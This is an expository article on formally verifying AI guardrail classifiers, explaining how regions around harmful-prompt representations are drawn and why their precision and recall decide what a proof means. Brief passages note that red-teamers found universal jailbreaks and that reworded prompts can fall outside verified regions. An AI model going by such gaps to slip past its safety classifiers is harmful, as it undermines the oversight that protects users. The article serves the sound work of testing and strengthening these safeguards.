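# Checking that a harmful region is the right one: precision and recall of specifications for safety classifiers

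## Guardrail classifiers, harmful regions and what a verifier checks

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores a prompt or a reply for harmfulness and flags it when the score exceeds a threshold. It runs alongside a chatbot or other language model and is separate from that model's own training to decline bad requests. Developers mostly evaluate these classifiers by running labelled texts through them, or paying people to attack them, and counting the misses. Formal verification provides a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that the classifier flags every member of some infinite set. To define such a set, a researcher can take the vectors that the classifier's network computes for known harmful prompts and draw a region around them. The researcher then tries to prove that the classifier flags every point in the region. The proof is only as useful as the region is accurate, and precision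 and recall measure that accuracy.

As of autumn 2026, guardrail classifiers screen the traffic of several leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and they also cover files, search results and anything else the model takes in. A request flagged for offensive cybersecurity may go to an older, less capable model, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists classifiers as one layer of protection, alongside refusals trained into the model and offline detection of abuse. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their experiments informed classifiers now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Bricken,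 Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic tuned that model's safeguards for robustness first, so benign technical work sometimes triggers them. Flags can still be rare. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a two-stage system in the background on a month of real Claude traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

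### From a prompt to a score

When someone types "How can I read my flatmate's private messages?", software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, gives each token a vector, which is a list of d numbers. It then recomputes these vectors layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. After the last layer, one of the vectors serves as a summary of the whole prompt. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) present *Beyond Red-Teaming* as the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers. They use the final token's vector in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, where information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the first token's vector in models such as BERT. This vector is the representation of the prompt, x = (x₁, …, x_d).

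The last step, the classification head, turns the representation into a score. It begins with a weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Training fixes the weights w and the offset b, so only x changes from prompt to prompt. The head then applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12. The classifier flags the text when σ(z) exceeds the threshold τ. If the flatmate prompt has z = 1.9, its score is 0.87, and a classifier with τ = 0.7 flags it.

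The sigmoid makes the score easier to read without changing how prompts rank, because it always increases with z. One can therefore apply the threshold to z directly. A score is above τ exactly when z is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 0.85 for τ = 0.7.

The choice of τ depends in practice on how many false alarms are acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set several of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

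Probes use the same kind of head but have no network of their own. A probe is a small classifier that reuses the vectors already computed inside the chatbot it guards, so the weighted sum is almost the only extra computation. Kramár and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both describe linear probes with this sum and this sigmoid. A developer can instead give the prompt to a general language model with instructions to judge it, and take the verdict from the model's written answer. That design has no trained head that turns a vector into a score, so the geometric method can't be applied to it.

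### Why "harmful" has no ready formula

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its failures, is the usual way to test a guardrail. Cunningham and colleagues tested one version of their system with a bounty programme, which produced 569,000 queries and found five serious vulnerabilities. No single attack in the programme drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks for that version, which are attack strategies that work across most questions in a domain. The bounty programme was a fair test, but its queries had not included these attacks.

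Kezins and colleagues conclude that red-teaming can rule out only the attacks somebody has tried. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, and although most are gibberish, no test programme will cover the rest.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but it needs an exact statement of what to prove, called the specification. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is easy to write: the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. A guardrail's specification is harder to write. Ideally it would require the classifier to flag every harmful prompt, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful prompts from the rest.

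Researchers who verify image classifiers also lack a formula for categories such as "picture of a stop sign". Instead, they can start from a photograph that everyone agrees shows a stop sign and let each pixel's brightness move up or down by at most a tiny amount ε. The resulting set, usually called an ε-ball, contains infinitely many pictures that all still look like the same stop sign. The specification can then require the classifier to give them all the same label. This works because a small change in the pixel values makes only a small change in what a person sees, so the original photograph's label applies to the whole set without any definition of a stop sign.

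Sentences have no such neighbourhood. There is no halfway point between "wine" and "water", and adding a word such as "not" can reverse what a sentence asks for. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must by law admit to being a machine when a user asks. "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" call for the same answer but share hardly any words. Edit distance would therefore put them far apart, and would put many pairs with opposite meanings close together.

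Kezins and colleagues therefore move the specification from the text to the representations. They collect prompts that people have labelled as harmful, run them through the classifier's network, and keep the resulting vectors. They then draw a region around these vectors, in the simplest case a box, and check whether the classifier flags every point inside it. A region can also consist of several boxes, or of a probability distribution fitted to the vectors. The labelled examples take the place of the missing definition. They hope that the network puts texts with similar meanings near one another, so that the space between known harmful prompts mostly belongs to other harmful prompts. Training a network to tell harmful prompts from benign ones gives some reason to expect this, but no theorem guarantees it, and how far it holds has to be measured for each network.

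### The exact check for a box

A verifier, as Casadio and colleagues describe it, takes a region of inputs and a set of outputs and determines whether any input in the region leads to an output in the set. For a guardrail, the output set has to represent failure, so the verifier checks whether the region contains a point whose score is at or below τ. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such a point exists, and the point is a counterexample to the specification. UNSAT means that no such point exists, which proves the specification. SAT is the bad result here, although it sounds like a pass, because the condition that can be satisfied describes a failure.

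For a box and a head of the kind described above, a short calculation always gives a definite answer, whereas verifiers for whole networks often use approximations and sometimes have to return "unknown". A box sets a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on each coordinate, and contains every point x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for all i from 1 to d. The task is to find the lowest score in the box.

Since the sigmoid always rises, the point with the lowest z also has the lowest score, and the sigmoid can wait until the end. The sum z contains one term wᵢxᵢ for each coordinate, and the limits on one coordinate do not depend on the values of the others. So each term can take its own minimum independently of the rest. If wᵢ is positive, the term is smallest at the lower limit, where it equals wᵢlᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, it is smallest at the upper limit, where it equals wᵢuᵢ. (If wᵢ is zero, the coordinate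 makes no difference.) Adding up the smallest terms gives

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

No point in the box has a z lower than z_min. If σ(z_min) exceeds τ, so does every other score in the box, and the verdict is UNSAT. If σ(z_min) does not exceed τ, the corner where z reaches z_min is a counterexample, because the box includes its corners, and the verdict is SAT. Kezins and colleagues prove the UNSAT case in an appendix.

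A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, a number with about 300 digits when d = 1,000. The formula finds the worst corner with one comparison per coordinate, so the method needs no search and runs in time proportional to d, even for a large model.

An invented example with two coordinates shows both verdicts. The weights are w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = −2, the offset is b = 0.5 and the threshold is τ = 0.7. Three harmful prompts, A, B and C, have the representations in the table below. The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 2 on the first axis and from −1 to 0.25 on the second. Because the first weight is positive and the second is negative, the worst case is at the lower limit of the first axis, 1, and the upper limit of the second, 0.25. That gives z_min = 1.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5 and a score of 0.818. This is above 0.7, so the verdict is UNSAT, which means the classifier flags every point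 in the box.

Adding a fourth harmful prompt, D, at (0.4, −0.5) stretches the box to the left, so its first axis now runs from 0.4 to 2. The worst corner moves to (0.4, 0.25), where z_min = 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the score is 0.646, so the verdict is SAT.

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | −1 | 4.0 | 0.982 |
| Prompt B | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.971 |
| Prompt C | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.905 |
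| Worst corner, box around A, B and C | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Prompt D | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.1 | 0.891 |
| Worst corner, box around all four | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

The classifier scores all four prompts, including D, well above the threshold. It fails at a corner of the box where there is no prompt, which combines the first coordinate of D with the second coordinate of C. A SAT verdict alone is therefore not evidence that the classifier misses any of the examples used to draw the box. The verdict also depends on the threshold. With the same head and prompts, the larger box passes at τ = 0.6, though a classifier with that lower threshold may also flag more harmless texts.

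Rewriting the formula shows why wide boxes are hard to verify. Let rᵢ be half the width of the box along axis i. Then z_min equals z at the centre of the box minus a deduction, which is the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ over all axes. In the first box, z at the centre is 3.5 and the deduction is 2; in the second, z at the centre is 3.05 and the deduction is 2.45. Every axis with a non-zero weight and some width adds to the deduction, and real representations have many axes. With 1,000 axes, each with a weight of size 0.05 and a half-width of 0.1, the deduction is 5. At τ = 0.7, the centre of the box would then need a score above 0.997 for the proof to succeed.

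### What the proof leaves out

The calculation starts from the vector x, so it covers only the head and not the network that computes x from the text. If a rewording moves a harmful prompt's representation out of the box, the proof no longer applies to that prompt, and the classifier may flag it or miss it. Kezins and colleagues list this among their limitations. They accept it because exact solvers can't handle the depth of a modern Transformer, and the faster approximate methods accumulate error from layer to layer until their bounds are too loose to be informative.

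Deployed systems also tend to have other parts besides a single head. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a second classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe's z at 0.55 and the second classifier's at 0.45. The probe's scores are also running averages over successive tokens. A proof about the probe's head at a single token would therefore cover only one part of that decision.

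The box check still works for the simplest probe tested by Kramár and colleagues, which computes the weighted sum for every token in the prompt and averages the results. This average equals the weighted sum of the average vector, so the check can use the average vector as the representation. Their stronger probes transform the vectors with a small extra network, then pick out the highest-scoring tokens or weight tokens by relevance. The resulting score is not a plain weighted sum of one vector, so the short proof does not apply.

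### Harmful points, region points, flagged points

Three sets of points in representation space are easy to confuse, and confusing them causes most misunderstandings about what a proof means.

The truly harmful points are the representations of all texts that a careful judge would call harmful, including texts that nobody has written yet. No one can list them all, so researchers rely on samples labelled by people, and the labels can be wrong. The points are separate rather than a solid region, because each text yields a single vector and there is no text halfway between two others. The set also has no clean boundary, because a network can place a harmless text very close to a harmful one.

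A researcher chose the region's limits, so we know exactly which points it contains. Any box with nonzero width contains infinitely many points, and nearly all of them correspond to no text. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between geometric regions and the meanings they are supposed to capture.

The points that the classifier flags are also known exactly. They are all the points on one side of the flat boundary where z equals ln(τ/(1 − τ)). In the two-dimensional example, this boundary is a straight line that cuts off one corner of the larger box.

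The verifier can return an exact answer because it only has to compare the region with the flagged points. An ordinary test of a classifier compares the harmful points, as far as the labelled samples represent them, with the flagged points. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. Region recall is the share of harmful examples whose representations fall inside the region, and region precision is the share of examples inside the region that are harmful. Both compare the harmful points with the region, so neither depends on the classifier's threshold. In the example, the corner at (0.4, 0.25) is in the region but is not flagged. We cannot tell from the calculation whether any harmful prompt has a representation there.

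## Why a proof about the wrong region tells you little

A verifier takes the region as given, so whoever draws the region has a lot of influence over the verdict. The specification requires the classifier to flag every point in the region. If the region is empty, every classifier passes, including one that never flags anything.

A region that covers the whole of representation space gives a SAT verdict however good the classifier is, if the head has any non-zero weight. Moving far enough along that weight's axis makes the score z arbitrarily low, so some point always falls below the threshold.

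In both cases we know the verdict before looking at the classifier, so the verdict is no evidence about the classifier. Verdicts on ordinary regions do depend on the classifier, but they also depend on the region's size. Removing points from a region can turn SAT into UNSAT but never the reverse. If the classifier flags at least one example inside a failed box, a researcher can get a proof by shrinking the box until only that example is left. Lowering the threshold far enough also produces a proof for any box with finite limits. To judge a proof, a reader therefore needs to know how much of the harmful material the region covers and how many harmless texts the classifier flags at that threshold.

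### What UNSAT implies about detection and false alarms

Two inequalities follow from the definitions alone, without any experiment. If the verdict is UNSAT, the whole region lies among the flagged points. The classifier therefore flags every harmful example inside the region, and it may flag others outside. Dividing both counts by the total number of harmful examples gives

classifier recall ≥ region recall

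The same reasoning works for benign examples. If the false-alarm rate is the share of benign examples that the classifier flags, then

false-alarm rate ≥ share of benign examples inside the region

Both inequalities assume that one counts the two sides on the same examples and keeps the threshold used in the proof.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and 230 of the harmful ones and 30 of the benign ones fall inside the region. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the classifier flags at least those 260 prompts, so its recall is at least 23% and its false-alarm rate is at least 3%. Although region precision is 88% (230 out of 260), the proof gives no information about the other 770 harmful prompts, which lie outside the region. The classifier might catch all of them or none. The proof also sets no upper limit on false alarms, since a classifier that flags all 2,000 prompts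 can pass too.

The second inequality can also rule out a proof before anyone runs the verifier. Suppose a test shows that the classifier flags only 10 of the same 1,000 benign prompts, or 1%. The region contains 30 of them, so the classifier leaves at least 20 points in the region unflagged, and the verdict must be SAT. Developers often want far fewer false alarms than that. With the 0.1% tolerance that Cunningham and colleagues chose for several classifiers, a proof would be possible only if the region contained at most one of the 1,000 benign prompts.

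### What a proof adds to a test

Anyone who has 1,000 labelled harmful prompts can run the classifier on them. If it flags 940, its recall on those prompts is 94%, and a proof that recall is at least 23% doesn't improve on that figure. The proof is useful for prompts that nobody has tested.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, extend the point about red-teaming to software in general. They argue that one working attack shows that a program is unsafe, but no finite number of passed tests shows that it is safe. Similarly, flagging 940 prompts doesn't guarantee that a guardrail will flag the next one. But if that prompt's representation lies inside a verified box, the classifier is certain to flag it, however it is worded.

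This certainty matters most against attackers. Recall measured on a test set describes prompts like those in the set, and attackers have good reason to write different ones. The proof holds for every prompt in the box, however people choose their prompts. But it doesn't cover prompts outside the box. In the example, 77% of the known harmful prompts are outside, so an attacker is unlikely to find it hard to write another.

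According to Kang and Kim, a proof of safety moves the risk to four other places rather than removing it completely. One of these is the definitions that determine what "safe" means. In a guardrail proof, the region serves as that definition because it is the only thing in the calculation that represents harm.

### Reading a verdict when the region has a fault

Kezins and colleagues warn that a region can be too large and include representations of safe texts, or too small and lack coverage. Either fault can occur with either verdict, and readers can draw a different conclusion from each combination.

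| Verdict | Region too small: leaves out harmful points | Region too large: takes in points that are not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | The classifier flags all harmful texts inside the region. How it treats those outside is unknown. | The classifier flags all harmful texts inside the region, and all benign ones inside it too. |
| SAT | A point in a mostly harmful area escapes the classifier. This suggests a weakness, and there may be others outside the region. | A point escapes, but it may be benign or belong to no text. Nothing follows yet about harmful texts. |

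An UNSAT result on a region that is too small is the easiest to misread. The proof is correct and reassuring, but the result doesn't indicate how many harmful texts lie outside the region.

An UNSAT result on a region that is too large can be very useful for safety. If the region contained every harmful text and a lot else, the proof would establish that the classifier's recall is 100%. Any benign texts in the region would be false alarms, but extra parts of the region that no text ever reaches would do no harm.

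When the result is SAT, the next step is to look for a real prompt that the classifier misses. Most points in a region correspond to no text, so even in a tightly drawn region, a counterexample only suggests a failure. A harmful text that scores at or below the threshold would demonstrate one. If the region is too large, the counterexample is even weaker evidence, because the classifier may be right to let that point through.

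A region can have both faults. The one in the example leaves out 770 harmful prompts and includes 30 benign ones. If the verifier returned SAT for it, nobody could tell from the verdict alone whether the classifier had missed something harmful or correctly cleared something harmless.

Researchers should measure a region's precision and recall on labelled examples before they run the verifier, and should not change the region afterwards. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust it until they get the result they want. Kang and Kim similarly require researchers to fix the formal system before choosing the statement to prove, because for any statement one could pick a system in which it is provable.

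### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In a 1984 article, Barry Boehm summed up verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" For a guardrail, verification means checking that the classifier flags everything in the region, and validation means checking that the region matches the harmful texts. Verification takes the region as given, so it cannot reveal a mismatch between the region and the harmful texts.

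*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes such a mistake in security software that AI coding agents wrote in SPARK, a programming language with proof tools. One of the programs implemented FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging encryption keys that comes in several sizes. A routine packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version. The prover still confirmed that the code was free of run-time errors, and the smallest version passed its ordinary tests. The mistake was discovered only when the larger versions failed tests that compare a program's output with known correct answers.

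The proofs in this case were correct, but a program can be free of run-time errors and still compute the wrong thing. Similarly, a classifier can flag everything in a small box while missing most harmful prompts. A set of examples with known answers exposed the error, and labelled prompts can expose a wrongly specified region in the same way.

Specifications that experts write by hand for neural networks can also be flawed. In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) study networks that control parts of computer systems, such as the picture quality of a video stream. Each specification consists of a box of inputs and a range of permitted outputs. One hand-written rule requires that if pieces of a video download faster than they play, the network should eventually stop choosing the lowest resolution. Jin and colleagues find that such rules cover only part of the possible inputs, and that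 some are too broad or wrong in unusual cases.

They therefore generate specifications from labelled data and score them on other labelled data. On their combined measure of precision and recall, the generated specifications did up to 53% better than the hand-written ones. (Their recall counts every example outside the boxes as a miss, whereas region recall counts only the harmful ones.) They also warn that a useless specification can score well on simple measures of coverage and accuracy. For example, one that permits every output is never wrong. Their results are a good reason to score specifications instead of trusting an expert's judgement. Guardrails are a harder case because an engineer can see that a limit on download speed is absurd, but a single coordinate of a representation usually has no meaning that anyone can read.

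### Proofs that pass for the wrong reason

Hardware engineers ran into the problem of the empty region decades ago, in a different form. They use model checkers, programs that check whether a rule holds for every possible behaviour of a design. If a wiring mistake prevents requests from ever occurring, the rule "every request eventually receives a reply" holds, and the model checker reports a pass. Engineers call such a pass vacuous.

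Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about its surroundings. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which the people doing the verification did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. It adds that some definitions of vacuity require slow detection algorithms, so an engineer may wait a long time for a warning of no interest. The 20% figure is for hardware and is not an estimate for guardrails, but it does show that specialists with good tools often proved things that meant less than they had thought.

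*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers now look for vacuous passes as a standard step. It finds no equivalent step for the hand-written checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work, so vacuous passes keep recurring there unnoticed.

A box around harmful representations is rarely empty, since it contains at least the examples used to draw it, but very few new harmful prompts may fall inside it. Counting how many held-out harmful examples do is therefore a reasonable check for vacuity. If none do, the first inequality guarantees only that recall is at least zero, which is true of any classifier. One could also run the verifier on the same region with a classifier known to miss many harmful prompts. If that classifier also passes, verification on this region does little to distinguish good classifiers from bad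 ones.

### The dispute over guarantees for AI

The wider debate about formal guarantees for AI is also mainly about whether anyone can write good enough specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system's outputs against that specification. Critics object, among other things, that nobody knows how to write the specification.

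Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can be deliberately cautious and list the states a system must avoid in one setting. Sometimes it is enough to prove something easier, such as that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. Narrow AI tools could search for gaps in a draft by generating surprising consequences or counterexamples. Every approach to AI safety faces a gap between what people intend and what they write down, but outsiders can at least inspect an explicit specification.

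Ammann also defends descriptions that are loose but sound. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, and a proof based on it remains valid. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the group drafted the proposal, replied that it was "risible" to claim that such descriptions are feasible without being vacuous. He thought the method suited closed, well-understood domains, which don't include natural language, and he wanted to see a working demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

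For a guardrail, a sound but loose region would contain every harmful text and some surplus. It would not be vacuous in Hatfield-Dodds's sense if the surplus contained few enough benign texts that a usable classifier could still pass. In the example above, region recall would have to rise from 23% to 100% while the share of benign prompts inside the region stayed within the developer's acceptable false-alarm rate. Labelled samples can show that a region falls short of this standard but not that it meets it, because no sample includes every harmful text that people might write, so Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger case on this point.

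Ammann's argument about inspection is only partly convincing here as well. The limits of a box are explicit, but they are hundreds or thousands of pairs of numbers, and no reader could recognise hate speech from them. An auditor would have to run labelled examples through the network and see which ones fall inside the box.

Surveys of the field mostly agree with the critics about present methods. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents and calls the specification bottleneck "real and underaddressed". When researchers translate ordinary language into formal statements, the results are usually well formed but often miss the intended meaning, so a proof based on them risks false assurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but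 adds that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, though further work may help.

Kezins and colleagues avoid the translation step by drawing the box from labelled examples. The box can still be wrong if the examples are unrepresentative, but that problem is easier to measure than a problem of wording. A researcher can draw the box without some of the harmful prompts, then count how many of those prompts fall inside it.

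## Building a region from labelled harmful examples

Building a region requires choosing which labelled examples to use, where in the network to read their vectors, and what shape to draw around them. The examples come first because no shape can make up for a poor set of them.

### Examples and labels

Kezins and colleagues work only with toxicity. Harms missing from their examples, such as help with self-harm or breaches of privacy, have no region and therefore no guarantee.

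Casadio and colleagues build regions for two other kinds of text that a chatbot should recognise. The first is questions that ask whether the chatbot is a machine, which come from R-U-A-Robot, a dataset of 6,800 questions. Casadio and colleagues count the 680 questions that the dataset's creators marked as ambiguous as positive, because they prefer a false alarm to a miss. The second is medical queries, which a cautious chatbot should decline to answer. These make up about half of a dataset of 2,917 queries. Of the medical queries, they keep only those that practitioners had labelled as medical.

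In both cases, the region surrounds the class the classifier should catch. The other class is everything else, and has no shared meaning that might make its vectors cluster.

If one harmless prompt in 10,000 is labelled harmful, measured accuracy barely changes, but that prompt can stretch a box around the harmful examples along many axes at once. Keeping only the harmful examples that the classifier already flags makes a proof easier, but it also makes the region depend on the classifier it is supposed to test.

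A builder with few examples can make more by rewording them. Casadio and colleagues add typing errors, delete or repeat words, and ask language models for paraphrases. They draw a small region around each sentence and its rewordings, whereas Kezins and colleagues enclose many different prompts together. Each rewording keeps the original's label, which sometimes doesn't fit the new wording.

### Where to read the vectors

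Kezins and colleagues use the vector that feeds the classification head because, they argue, it contains the most context. The short exact check also works only there, because a region drawn at an earlier layer would first have to pass through all the later layers.

Casadio and colleagues use a ready-made sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector, and train a small classifier on vectors of 30 numbers. Because the classifier has a hidden layer of 128 units, its score is not a plain weighted sum, so they need general-purpose verifiers. They mostly use ERAN, which approximates, and Marabou, which can give exact answers for such networks.

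Marabou proved up to 73% of the medical regions with a 22-million-parameter encoder, but at most 25% with a 2.7-billion-parameter one. Each encoder maps texts to vectors differently, so a region built from one encoder's vectors can't be used with another's. The region also has to be rebuilt if the encoder is retrained, though not if only the small classifier on top is.

### One box, and a better angle for it

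The simplest region is the box that spans the examples' smallest to largest values on each axis. Computing it takes one pass through the examples, and it always contains all of them, so a single outlier can add a lot of empty space. Adding an example never shrinks the box, so it can't reduce the number of held-out harmful prompts or benign prompts inside.

Boxes also fit badly when the points form a slanted cloud. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a better set of axes. The first axis is the direction along which the sum of the points' squared coordinates is largest. Each later axis is chosen the same way from the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The d axes form the columns of a matrix V. The builder computes each point's new coordinates, x̃ = Vᵀx, and takes the minimum and maximum of each coordinate.

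The head's weights still refer to the old axes, so Kezins and colleagues rotate them as well, w̃ = Vᵀw. Because the columns of V have length one and are at right angles to each other, VVᵀ is the identity matrix, and

w̃ · x̃ = wᵀVVᵀx = w · x

Every text keeps exactly the same score. The check for a box then applies to the rotated limits and weights without approximation.

The invented head from earlier has weights 1.5 and −2, offset 0.5 and threshold 0.7. For the points from three harmful prompts, SVD gives the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the head's weights along these directions are 0 and −2.5.

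| Prompt | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1.4, −2.3) | (−2.5, −1) | 3.0 |
| Q | (2.6, 0.7) | (2.5, −1) | 3.0 |
| R | (0.9, −1.2) | (0, −1.5) | 4.25 |

The box aligned with the original axes measures 4 by 3, an area of 12. Its lowest-scoring corner, (−1.4, 0.7), has z = −3 and a score of 0.05, so the verdict is SAT. The rotated box measures 5 by 0.5, an area of 2.5. Its lowest z is 3.0, a score of 0.95, so the verdict is UNSAT. This example favours rotation because the cloud lies parallel to the classifier's boundary. Rotation would help less if the cloud stretched towards the boundary.

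SVD doesn't guarantee the tightest rotated box, although both papers describe it that way. It uses all the points to choose the box's directions, but only the outermost points along those directions determine the box's size. If most of the points lie along the diagonal of a rectangle and a few mark its corners, SVD tilts the axes towards the diagonal, and the box can be larger than it was before rotation. Rotation usually removes empty space, which tends to raise precision, but it may also exclude held-out harmful prompts that the looser box contained.

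The equality above holds only if all d directions are kept. *ANTONIO* (2023), the tool paper from which Kezins and colleagues adapted their boxes, lists dimension reduction, clustering and rotation as ways to refine a box. Dimension reduction drops directions and, with them, part of the weighted sum, so a head trained on the full vectors would no longer give the same scores.

### The convex hull and its cost

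The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, and it consists of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it looks like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. The hull lies inside every box that contains the same points, so it can't contain more benign prompts or more held-out harmful prompts than the box does.

Casadio and colleagues consider the hull ideal but impractical to compute. The number of steps needed to construct it grows like p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, so 10,000 points in only 30 dimensions would take about 10⁶⁰ steps.

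This construction is unnecessary for a classifier that uses a plain weighted sum. If a point is a weighted average of examples, its z is the same weighted average of their z values, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The classifier therefore flags the whole hull exactly when it flags every example used to build it, and running it once on each of those examples is enough for the proof. A researcher can check whether a held-out prompt lies inside the hull by solving a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem, without listing the hull's faces.

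Low recall is the more serious problem. In a space with many dimensions, a new prompt can easily fall outside the hull by differing slightly in a direction that the examples don't cover. Casadio and colleagues rejected faster methods that construct only part of the hull, because the resulting regions contained almost no sentences.

A zonotope starts from a centre c and adds line segments in chosen directions g₁, g₂ and so on, so it can slant in ways a box can't. For a single weighted sum, its lowest z is w · c + b − Σ|w · gᵢ|, which is still as easy to compute as the lowest z for a box. Casadio and colleagues compared the two shapes using CORA, a verifier that supports both. On the same medical classifier, CORA verified 56% of the zonotopes and 29% of the rotated boxes. But Marabou, another verifier, verified 82% of the rotated boxes, so the choice of verifier mattered more than the shape.

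### Several boxes

If harmful prompts form separate groups, a single box around all of them also encloses the space between the groups. A builder can instead sort the points into clusters and draw a box around each one. The verifier checks each box separately, so a failure in one does not invalidate the proofs for the others.

Casadio and colleagues use k-means, where the builder chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Every example, including outliers, ends up in a cluster. If all the boxes have the same axes as the single large box, each lies inside it, so together they can't contain more benign or harmful prompts than it does. This isn't guaranteed when each cluster's box has its own rotation.

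Kezins and colleagues don't know in advance how many groups there are, so they use HDBSCAN, which finds crowded areas. For each point, it measures the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, which is short in a crowd and long in empty space. It then treats any two points as at least as far apart as the larger of their two neighbour distances, which pushes isolated points further away. It joins all the points with the shortest possible set of links, then splits them into groups by removing the longest links first. A group with at least the minimum cluster size can become a cluster, and the algorithm keeps the clusters that last longest as it removes more links. The remaining points count as noise.

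Kezins and colleagues draw boxes only around the clusters, so a noise point is covered only if it happens to fall inside one. Region recall can therefore be below 100% even on the construction set. Leaving out the noise points keeps them from stretching the boxes, which should help precision, but it also leaves out unusual kinds of harm.

They set m equal to the minimum cluster size, so one number controls the result. A low value allows many small, tight boxes, while a high value merges or drops small groups. They try a range of values and, among those that give more than one cluster, keep the one whose clusters best match the labelled examples.

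The clustering compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, because direction tends to reflect meaning. But a box depends on length too. Two vectors that point the same way can belong to the same cluster even if one is twice as long as the other, and the box must be large enough to hold both.

### Cutting out benign examples

Clustering often leaves some benign examples inside the boxes. Casadio and colleagues exclude them with an algorithm that shrinks each box. For each benign example in a box, the algorithm finds the nearer face on every axis and counts how many harmful examples would also be excluded if that face moved just past the benign one. It then moves the face that excludes the fewest harmful examples.

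Suppose six harmful prompts have the representations A (0, 2), B (3, 0), C (5, 6), D (7, 3), E (9, 1) and F (10, 4). Their box runs from 0 to 10 on the first axis and from 0 to 6 on the second. It also contains two benign prompts, G and H.

| Benign prompt | Option on the first axis | Option on the second axis | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (8, 5) | Lower the upper limit to just under 8: lose E and F | Lower the upper limit to just under 5: lose C | Second axis |
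| H (1, 3) | Raise the lower limit to just above 1: lose A | Lower the upper limit to just under 3: lose D and F | First axis |

The final box excludes both benign prompts and keeps four of the six harmful ones. On these examples, precision has risen from 75% to 100% and recall has fallen from 100% to 67%.

The 100% is automatic, because the algorithm used these same benign prompts to place the faces. Testing whether precision has really improved requires other benign prompts. The algorithm also handles benign examples one at a time and considers only the nearer faces, so another sequence of cuts might keep more harmful prompts in the region.

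Shrinking the box may not make the proof much easier, because the new face stops just short of G and the box still contains points almost identical to G. If the classifier correctly scores G well below the threshold, those points also score below it, and the verdict is SAT. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can make large regions impossible to verify in this way, and suggest looking for cleverer ones.

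### A probability distribution

All these shapes have hard edges. Kezins and colleagues also fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful vectors as a blend of K bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = Σ π_c N(x; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the share of component c, μ_c is its centre, and the covariance matrix Σ_c describes its width and slant. The density p(x) is high where harmful examples are common. Kezins and colleagues define the region as all points whose density is above the 5th percentile. If that percentile is taken over the construction examples, 95% of them are inside the region.

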